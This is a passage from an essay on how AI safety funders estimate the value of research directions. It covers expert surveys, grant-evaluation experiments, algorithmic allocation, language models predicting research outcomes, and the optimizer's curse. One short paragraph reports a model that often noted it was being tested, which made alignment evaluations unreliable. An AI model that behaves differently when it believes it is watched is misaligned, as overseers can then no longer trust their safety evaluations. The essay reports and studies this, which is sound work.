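Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this compression in *AI Security Priorities*. Fourteen experts rated projects from 1 to 5 for importance at a workshop run by the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular. The researchers then converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the experts had seen. A project that everyone rates 4 gets 10 points, while one that half the panel rates 5 and half rates 3 gets 50.5, although both average 4 on the original scale.

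They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

importance / (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing work. Including both changed the order completely. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, with 46.9 points, but a shared hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness despite scoring only 8.75 points for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out.

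This formula accounts for neglectedness, which the promise score covers only indirectly. But effort is another rating, so the result still isn't a benefit per dollar. Stretching the scale also magnifies disagreement. Research on proving that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions ranked tenth for importance, with 35.2 points, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 42.6. With at most 14 raters, the standard error is at least 11 points, about the same as the gap between first and tenth place.

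A finding is more convincing when both surveys support it. Both panels thought confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, was important but hard to achieve. The 2026 list still warrants some caution because Irregular sells security testing and audits, and the paper recommends developing standards for both. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

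### Asking for probabilities instead

Experts can give probabilities when asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from a project based at MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

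For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under the first assumption, the average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 12.8% for false or misleading information. Scoring the five levels from 1 to 5 and taking an average hides this difference, because the two risks then have almost equal scores of 3.49 and 3.44.

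The samples were also larger, with between 34 and 163 experts rating each risk, while no area in the 2025 survey had more than 16 ratings. But these experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may have affected the order. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth when everyone picked their top three concerns from the full list. The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include $100 billion losses, so a funder who mainly wants to prevent human extinction learns little from the probabilities.

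The larger limitation for choosing research is that Saeri and colleagues ranked dangers and, as they acknowledge, left tractability "untouched". Research may be able to do little about a severe danger. The difference between the two assumptions looks more useful. The experts' probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about ten percentage points lower when they assumed pragmatic efforts. A $10 million research programme responsible for a hundredth of that reduction would lower the probability by 0.1 points, as much as direction A in the earlier example does when it succeeds. However, nobody estimated what share a programme would contribute. The experts also received only a brief description of the efforts, so they may have imagined quite different measures, and the study gave no costs.

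The same format would work for research directions. An expert could estimate how much giving $10 million to direction A would reduce risk by spreading 100 points over several possible amounts, according to how likely each is, and then do the same for direction B. A funder could enter those answers into a Monte Carlo model, which is impossible with a score for how promising a direction is. Experts may not be able to make such estimates accurately.

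### A list that everyone can sign

Another approach is to agree on a list of research priorities without ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee combined existing research agendas into a draft, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The final document covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, but gives no scores.

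Leaving out the ranking probably made agreement easier, since nobody had to accept that their own field should get less. A funder can use the list to check for gaps but not to decide what to cut. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which followed a second conference in May 2026, added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. The consensus now groups the most urgent work by type of risk, still without scores. Its priorities include measuring how far AI has automated AI research, which is close to one of the areas the 2025 survey dropped for lack of ratings.

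The written descriptions also contain information that a score would leave out. For example, Casper and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. A survey respondent might rate this area 5 for importance, but funding efforts to get companies to use existing methods could achieve more than funding the invention of new ones.

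### The ratings after nearly two years

Respondents to the 2025 survey judged what $10 million could do in two years, a period that ends in early 2027. O'Brien and colleagues asked them which indicators would best measure progress but did not set a standard for any area in advance, so any check of the respondents' judgments will be rough.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have advanced. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. Researchers have also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. Tests of hacking have shown large gains in models' abilities. Some developers report that their tests can no longer rule out a high level of risk, and the field needs harder ones.

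Progress on tests for deception is less clear. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6's outputs often included statements that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Researchers have become better at noticing this problem, but it has also grown. Similarly, developers now use AI systems to oversee AI agents, which makes oversight possible on a larger scale but means that the overseeing systems must be checked too.

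The weakest case is the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities, which was supposed to make sudden jumps less surprising. Researchers can now track the length of the software tasks that models complete and extrapolate the trend. But Casper and colleagues write that developers often discover unexpected capabilities after release, and that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

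Most of the top five areas have produced measurable results, which is weak evidence in favor of the survey's ranking. AI companies and governments had their own reasons to pay for this work, so the results might have come without an extra $10 million. Money for lower-ranked areas might also have achieved just as much.

The ratings of theoretical work most need a second look. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If AI can prove hard theorems, the tractability ratings from early 2025 are probably too low for areas whose problems people can state precisely.

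One such area is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. It ranked 54th, with 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. If its tractability matched the top-ranked area's 4.25, its score would rise from 11.8 to 16.2 and it would rank 19th. Higher tractability helps much less in areas that respondents thought unimportant. Research on how neural networks optimise scored 2.00 for importance, so even the maximum tractability of 5 would raise it only to 64th.

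Even in formal verification, stating exactly what the system must never do may be harder than proving that it won't. The statement has to apply to a large neural network and everything connected to it. This is feasible for a narrow property, such as a server never sending out a model's weights. But nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that a model does what its users intend, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't supply one. A new survey should ask about specification and proof separately, because AI has made proofs much more tractable but may have done little for specification.

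## How well people judge the value of research

A well-designed questionnaire helps only if the experts who answer it can judge the value of research. One check is to have people value the same work by two methods and see whether their answers agree. Nuño Sempere did this in 2022 in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers valued the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Sempere chose people with good judgment who already knew something about the grants. They were judging the grants four years later, which should have been easier than judging new proposals.

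In the first method, an app showed participants pairs of grants and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. Such answers can contradict each other. Someone might say X is worth three times Y and Y is worth twice Z, which makes X worth six times Z. The same person might then say X is worth only four times Z. The app turned all of a person's answers into a single set of values.

In the second, hierarchical method, participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One participant estimated that a year of his work would reduce existential risk by 0.03%.

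Five of the six researchers used both methods on each of nine grants, which gave 45 pairs of 90% intervals, with both intervals in a pair coming from the same person. In 19 of the pairs, the two intervals did not overlap. One researcher's intervals did not overlap for one grant, and another's did not overlap for six.

If two intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. So at least 19 of the 90 intervals missed, whereas only about nine would if the 90% intervals were accurate. The real number of misses is probably higher, because overlapping intervals can miss too. Sempere thought the intervals were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. The instructions may have contributed, because they were unclear about whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value, which is less uncertain.

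Many of the researchers attributed most of the value to a single grant. One attributed 71% to the grant for the governance research group GovAI, which had received about a tenth of the money, and 21% to the runner-up. The researchers generally saw several other grants as close to worthless, and disagreed about whether some had done harm. If value is this concentrated, a funder mainly needs to recognise the best one or two proposals, and mistakes about the order of the rest matter little.

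### Agreement after a discussion

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and then made new estimates. These mostly agreed. For one grant, the six intervals, on a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100, were:

- 48 to 90
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180
- −16 to 54
- 0.1 to 1,000

All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54. But this is weak evidence of agreement, because an interval from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other. One of these people thought the grant might have done harm, and another was fairly sure it had produced at least about half of the total value.

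Sempere regarded the convergence as only a weak sign of accuracy. People may come to agree because they have learned the same facts or deferred to whoever knows most about a grant, both of which could improve the estimates, but they may also give in to social pressure. These participants were friends or colleagues of the organiser, and all had received the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's opinions. If the briefing overrated a grant, their discussion might not reveal the mistake. Sempere suggested having a separate group estimate the values independently and comparing the results.

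The exercise took 20 to 40 person-hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere concluded that quick comparisons like these could be useful for finding disagreements or getting a first estimate where none existed. For important decisions, Sempere recommended modelling how the grant would have its effect.

### Exchange rates between grants

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a similar exercise with more people and a wider range of options. The author asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, how they would trade different goods against each other. The author kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of those rejected came from people who had failed a comprehension question. The survey measured value in extra technical researchers graduating from a programme like MATS. The median respondent valued $1 million in the hands of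 a good grantmaker at eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

By the same medians, improving US government policy on AI by five percentage points was worth about 65 researchers, 13 technical AI academics or $8.1 million. One commenter thought this was far too low because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement.

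A third commenter objected that "5%" was very badly defined. If it meant making the government 5% more competent at handling AI risk, and its competence was close to zero, the commenter argued, a few dozen good explanatory videos would be enough. The questionnaire's fuller definition was still vague. Two respondents could therefore agree on all the facts and give very different answers, or give the same answer while imagining quite different improvements.

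The survey used researchers as a yardstick, which has the same problem. Two people who both fit its description of an exceptional researcher might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more, according to one commenter. Splitting respondents by policy or technical experience hardly changed the results, and a commenter who analysed the data found that support for technical work, policy and outreach formed sensible clusters. This suggests that people answered thoughtfully, but it doesn't show that their exchange rates were right.

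Exchange rates can at least reveal contradictions for funders to investigate. A commenter familiar with MATS's costs said that adding one person to a cohort cost only a fifth to a quarter of the roughly $100,000 at which respondents valued a researcher. Taken literally, this means $100,000 spent on extra places would produce four or five researchers, worth $400,000 to $500,000 to the respondents. They should then want MATS to expand, unless they think the extra people would be much weaker than the typical graduate. Another commenter raised that possibility, and added that other organisations had already paid for much of the participants' earlier training.

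### Letting an algorithm combine the judgments

Sempere's participants talked until they mostly agreed, and the survey's author took the median. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the donor Jaan Tallinn, uses a method that preserves disagreement. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round in which twelve recommenders evaluated applications. For each applicant, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be and how the value of each further dollar falls as the grant grows. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. Tallinn uses similar curves to set how much to defer to each recommender. An algorithm then allocates the money in small steps, giving each slice of a recommender's share to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good.

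In this invented example, Ann, Ben and Cara each have $200,000 to allocate between two projects. The value of an extra dollar falls linearly from the first dollar until it reaches zero.

| Project | First dollar, to Ann | First dollar, to Ben and Cara | Worth nothing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular project | 6 | 6 | $1 million |
| Long shot | 10 | 0 | $200,000 |

Ben and Cara put all their money into the popular project, while Ann starts with the long shot. Once the long shot has received $105,000, another dollar there is worth 4.7 to her. By then Ben and Cara have put $211,000 into the popular project, so another dollar there is also worth 4.7 to her. From that point Ann divides her money between the two projects so that these values stay equal. The long shot ends up with $136,000 and the popular project with $464,000.

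If the three averaged their values first, the first dollar given to the long shot would be worth 3.3, and the long shot would get only $41,000. The fund also tried this kind of averaging in 2024. A simulated "mean recommender" allocated $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended, and the individual recommenders, organised in three tracks, allocated the rest. The Topos Institute received $213,000 from one track and nothing from the other two or the mean recommender.

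Larks points out that an application gets funded if any one evaluator really likes it, unless the others can talk that person out of it. This suits research in which a few successes provide most of the value, as Sempere's participants believed, but one enthusiastic evaluator's mistake can also get a bad project funded.

The allocation also depends on how much money a recommender thinks an applicant can use. Suppose the long shot's founders persuade Ann that they could use $400,000 instead of $200,000. The best use of the money is no better than before, so the first dollar is still worth 10 to her, but the value of further dollars now falls half as fast. She therefore raises the grant by almost half, to her whole $200,000.

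The 2024 announcement allows a comparison between two judgments of the same applicants, though it doesn't assess how earlier grants turned out. Some applicants had received "speculation grants" before the round ended. In seven cases, these were larger than the amounts the process later recommended, by about $850,000 in total. A laboratory at the Australian National University had received $480,000, fifteen times the $32,000 later recommended. The comparison doesn't show which judgment was better.

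The process is well suited to evaluation because it produces numbers that somebody could check against later results. The recommenders' original value curves would be a better record to check than their final grants, which are a poor guide because, as Larks notes, someone else may fund all of an evaluator's favourites first. Granted AI lists a 2026 round of $20 million to $40 million. If the fund keeps the curves from that round and asks independent reviewers in 2029 what each project achieved, it could find out which recommenders' judgments predicted the results.

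### Ideas rated before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) made a comparison of this kind for AI research ideas. In the study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas about language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the other 24. The ideas covered seven topics, including safety, and mostly concerned new ways of prompting a model.

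Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas in an earlier study. The 43 researchers then spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the core method. Another 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, with four or five reviewers per project. The table shows the average scores out of ten and the correlation between the ideas' scores before and after the experiments.

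| | Human: before | Human: after | Correlation | AI: before | AI: after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 | 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI system's ideas to be more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI system's ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four measures. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI system's scores also fell more than the human scores did, and this larger fall was statistically significant. Many of the first reviewers had assumed, when scoring an idea, that its experiments would succeed, which the later reviewers could check against the results. One of the first reviewers wrote that the outcome was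 "pretty hard to predict" and that the method might not work at all.

The human ideas are more informative for a funder. Their average effectiveness score hardly changed, so the first reviewers were right about the group as a whole. But the correlation of 0.02 means that the ideas those reviewers expected to work best did no better than the others. Knowing that a group of proposals averages about 4.8 out of ten does little to help a funder choose among them.

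With only 19 human ideas, these correlations are imprecise. The true correlation for the overall score could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores are also opinions, so disagreement among reviewers would keep the correlation well below one even if the first group had excellent judgment. Si and colleagues chose ideas that a person could test within three months, and larger projects may be easier or harder to judge. Still, the study gives no reason to rely on small differences between proposals' scores.

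Carrying out an idea gives a better answer than reviewing it, but costs more. The researchers in the study earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so carrying out an idea cost about $2,700 in pay, plus computing, compared with $50 for a review. A few thousand dollars is still very little to spend on a first test when choosing between two large programmes.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Experts might do better if they only had to say which of two ideas would work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods that published papers had compared. A pair might be two ways to get around a model's safety restrictions, and the winner would be the one that succeeded more often on most of the tests.

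Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, voted on which idea was better in pairs from their own topic. The majority was right about 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Even the best person in each group, chosen after the answers were known, averaged only 60%. When the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, the researchers often chose it anyway.

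This test had only 45 pairs, so a group with a true accuracy of 60% could quite easily have scored 48.9%. The participants also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, while a funder's advisers might spend days on a proposal.

Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the 75.8% agreement among reviewers on paper decisions at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Much of the agreement in both cases could arise by chance. Each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. Two reviewers who each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly on rejections.

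The experts agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance, but their shared answer was no more accurate than chance. Sempere's caution about convergence applies here too. A panel that agrees about a proposal may only share an intuition, so the funder needs other evidence that the intuition is sound.

Even modest accuracy would help, though. Suppose that in each pair of $10 million proposals, one would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points and the other by 0.02. Funding one at random would cut the risk by 0.04 points on average. Choosing the better one 64% of the time would cut it by about 0.046 points on average, the same improvement as adding $1.4 million to a $10 million budget spent at random.

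This accuracy is hard to measure from funders' records, because only funded proposals produce results. If a funder supports only proposals that scored at least eight out of ten, it cannot tell from its records whether proposals that scored five would have done worse. Funding a few lower-scoring proposals chosen at random would provide a comparison. The funder would lose little by doing this if the scores turned out to mean little, and could rely on them with more confidence if they turned out to be accurate.

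### Language models as judges of research

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to make the same predictions, using the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. The system could search for related papers published before its cut-off date. It correctly judged 64.4% of the 45 pairs given to the experts and 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test. Without this training, the leading models they tested did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

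The system judged only seven more of the 45 pairs correctly than the experts did, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The result on the full test is much more certain. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which could not have been in the model's training data, the system was right 63.6% of the time, but that sample is too small to rule out luck.

A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reported 77.1% for a far smaller model trained on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.1%. The pairs left out near-ties, which are the hardest cases. A funder's shortlist often consists of near-ties, because the funder has already rejected the clearly weaker proposals.

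Newer models can also estimate how large an effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three AI models propose and test changes to machine learning programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For half of the changes, the researchers asked for something that would make the results worse. Five models then predicted the effects of 269 changes from a description and the code.

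Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results (an R² of 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76% and had an R² of 0.38. The 82% isn't comparable with the 77% in the earlier studies, because it may be easier to recognise a harmful change than to rank two methods that researchers both hoped would work. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that Opus rates highest from a large set would on average give 70% of the gain from the best idea, because that fraction is the square root of R².

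Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of large changes. For every point of actual change, Opus predicted 0.61 points on average. But someone choosing experiments has to estimate the actual change from the prediction. The slope in that direction is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49 / 0.61, which is about 0.8. So when Opus predicts a gain of one point, the actual gain averages about 0.8 points. A funder who uses the predictions to choose projects should therefore lower Opus's by about a fifth and GPT-6 Astra's by about a third, even though the models underestimate the changes that turn out to be large.

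Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. Before relying on a model, a funder would need a record of its accuracy on similar research, which may not exist for a new research direction.

### AI forecasters and questions without answers

AI systems have also become good at forecasting events outside research. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

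Some people still outperform individual programs, since professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, much more than the top ten did. A larger panel is not necessarily better if most of the people or programs added to it are weak.

AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. So a funder who needs a probability for a clearly defined, near-term event can now get a good one cheaply.

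Questions in these tournaments are resolved within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes and organisers can identify the best forecasters. We won't find out that quickly how much a research direction such as interpretability has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Without answers, we can't tell which forecasters are good at judging the value of research, or whether skill at short-term questions carries over.

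The studies of research ideas are closer to a funder's problem, but they measure success on tests that somebody has already chosen. For example, the measure that Google DeepMind's interpretability team used for sparse autoencoders turned out to be a poor guide to their usefulness. With a model that predicted every result on that measure correctly, the team could have identified the version that would score best, but still not known whether the technique was worth developing.

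Funders can avoid part of the difficulty by asking about intermediate steps rather than a direction's overall value. For example, they could ask whether a direction's method will detect hidden behaviour in a leading model by the end of 2027, and whether a large developer will use it in a published pre-release audit by the end of 2028. Both questions will have answers, and they correspond to the chance of a usable result and the chance of adoption in the model of direction A. An AI forecaster could estimate these chances for hundreds of proposals and build a record that the funder can check.

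However, the choice between A and B depended far more on how much the method would reduce the risk if developers adopted it. A funder still has to estimate that with the kind of judgment that Sempere's participants used, and the participants' two methods often gave incompatible answers.

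## False precision and the overrating of top choices

A model built on rough judgments like these can produce results that look more reliable than the judgments themselves. Analysts cause this in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest form of false precision is reporting more digits than the inputs support. The model of direction A gives 0.0425 percentage points, but one input's range spans a factor of 100, so the last two digits mean nothing. The 2025 expert survey's top score of 21.25 had the same problem, since it came from three or four people's ratings. Rounding fixes this. To one significant digit, A and B are both worth 0.04 percentage points, which fairly describes how they compare.

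Rounding doesn't fix intervals that are too narrow. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, define calibration as the match between an expert's stated probabilities and what happens, so a calibrated expert's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. A narrow interval can also change the result. If the expert had given A's risk reduction a tenfold range instead of a hundredfold one, around the same median, A's benefit would fall from 0.042 points to 0.020, half of B's, because very high draws would be rarer.

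An analyst can also get the structure of the model wrong, and then no range for the inputs will cover the error. In the model of A, the research either helps or does nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A's method will reassure a developer into releasing a dangerous system, adding 0.2 points to the risk. A's benefit then falls by 0.02 points and B moves ahead. Widening the ranges in the original model would not reveal this, because every draw would still be positive. Extrapolating beyond the data is another structural error. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, borrows an example from John D. Cook. A drug's effect may rise in a straight line between 10 and 100 milligrams, but nobody would expect the line to continue to a kilogram.

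### Why the winner disappoints

A funder who avoids all three faults will still tend to overrate whichever direction ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten directions would each cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 points, and the funder's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation, s, of 0.02 points. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But since the directions are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error.

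If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, each has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5s. The chance that all ten are below 1.5s is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the largest error is above 1.5s half the time. Its average is also about 1.5s. The funder therefore expects 0.07 points from the winner but gets 0.04 on average.

A longer list makes the disappointment worse. The average overestimate is about 0.6s with two directions, 1.9s with the 21 in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, and 2.4s with the 76 that the 2025 survey ranked. Errors in this field are often better described as factors than as fixed amounts. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, the winner among ten equal directions will look about five times as good as it is, and the winner among 76 about 14 times.

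Real directions are not equally good, which reduces the problem. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the best one is chosen 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07 standard deviations. The original paper gave overestimates of 0.22 and zero because of a mistake in the simulation, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly as the gaps widen than that paper reported.

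In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the "curse" is an over-optimistic forecast, not necessarily a bad choice. Gelman and two colleagues had studied it independently in plans that involve many later choices. For example, a funder might plan to run pilots in 20 fields and then back the better-looking of two projects in each. If the two projects are always equally good, the estimated value of the plan will be too high by about 0.6s per field. Averaging over the fields won't help, because the errors all go in the same direction. A value-of-information calculation also assumes that the funder will pick the best option later, so noisy estimates of the payoffs can make a study look more valuable than it is.

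### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would believe about a direction's value before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and the estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value v, given the estimate, is proportional to:

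exp(−(v − m)² / 2t²) × exp(−(x − v)² / 2s²)

The left-hand factor gets smaller as v moves away from the prior mean, and the right-hand factor gets smaller as v moves away from the estimate. Their product is another normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where (v − m)/t² = (x − v)/s². Solving for v gives:

adjusted estimate = (m/t² + x/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). It equals m + k(x − m), where k = t²/(t² + s²), so the funder keeps a fraction k of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean. If all directions are equally good, t and k are both zero, and every direction gets the same adjusted value.

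In this invented example, the funder thinks that spending $10 million on a research direction cuts the risk by 0.02 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points across directions.

| | Well-studied direction | Speculative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate (points) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fraction kept (k) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted estimate (points) | 0.044 | 0.032 |

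The well-studied direction is the better choice, even though the speculative one had a much higher raw estimate. The speculative direction would have needed a raw estimate above 0.14 to be preferable.

The adjustment changes the order only because the two estimates differ in reliability. If all the estimates had the same error and the same prior, k would be the same for all of them, and m + k(x − m) would always be higher for a higher x. With k at 0.5, for instance, raw estimates of 0.08 and 0.06 become 0.05 and 0.04. The funder should then make the same choice as before but expect less from it. The lower expectation matters when the funder decides how much to spend, or whether to spend the money on something else.

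The funder can estimate the standard deviation of the prior from the raw estimates for the listed directions, given the size of their errors. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the raw estimates is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the errors one of 0.02, the true values have a standard deviation of √(0.0009 − 0.0004), or about 0.022. To estimate the size of the errors, the funder could have two analysts assess each direction separately and compare their results, though this misses any error that both analysts make.

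### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied the idea to charitable giving in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Some donors were multiplying rough guesses together and taking the product as the value of a gift, reasoning that it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky argued that they were ignoring how reliable the guesses were. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

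Karnofsky applied the precision formula to charities, with mathematics by Dario Amodei. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and an action is claimed to be worth X with an error whose standard deviation is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. When the error grows in proportion to the claim, raising the claim above 1 therefore lowers its adjusted value.

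Karnofsky used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. The formula also shows why a fixed discount doesn't protect against the mugging. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001X, which the stranger can make as large as they like by raising X.

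Karnofsky did not want donors to put every estimate through the formula, believing that a written prior leaves out most of what an experienced person knows and that, when a calculation is too rough, "the loss of accuracy outweighs the gains to transparency". Karnofsky advised donors to prefer well-grounded estimates and to trust conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The formula supports the second recommendation. If three independent estimates all put the speculative direction at 0.08 points, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.023, and the adjusted value would rise from 0.032 to 0.046, just ahead of the well-studied direction.

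Karnofsky also argued, less convincingly, that people who follow expected values have no reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of an option that looks promising on weak evidence. This is true of donors who use only single-number estimates, but donors who use ranges can calculate the value of information, which is often highest for such options.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that estimates do need adjusting, but that this is an objection to using raw numbers, not to maximising expected value. Amodei answered that the practical objection was just as important. Maximising expected value might be the right goal in theory, but people who write down probabilities and payoffs may do worse at it than people who use simpler rules. A funder can accept Ord's point about the goal and still need evidence about which method better achieves it.

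### Priors that bury the best research

The adjusted estimate depends on a prior that is itself a guess. Karnofsky acknowledged this, and recalled that little-known beers overtook the old favourites when BeerAdvocate appeared to reduce the number of extra reviews. The commenter David Barry gave an example from global health. Suppose a programme that seems to save a life for $100 is at the edge of the top 5% of its kind. If the middle 95% of such programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, it saves a life for about $260.

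The shape of the prior matters even more for rare, very valuable research. Suppose a new direction has a raw estimate of 0.4 points, with an error of 0.1. Under the normal prior used above, the funder keeps only 4% of the gap between the raw estimate and the prior mean. The adjusted value is 0.035 points, below the well-studied direction. A true value of 0.4 is practically impossible under that prior because it is 19 standard deviations above the mean.

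Now suppose one direction in 100 is exceptional and worth 0.4 points, while the rest are as before. An exceptional direction would be about 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary one to get an estimate close to 0.4. The estimate therefore raises the chance that this direction is exceptional from 1% to 91%, and its adjusted value is 0.37 points, ten times higher than before. Even if only one direction in 1,000 were exceptional, the adjusted value would be 0.22 points. Global health has had such exceptions, including the eradication of smallpox, and a funder whose prior rules them out will reject them however good the evidence is.

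GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses medians because priors with very long tails produced unrealistically high means.

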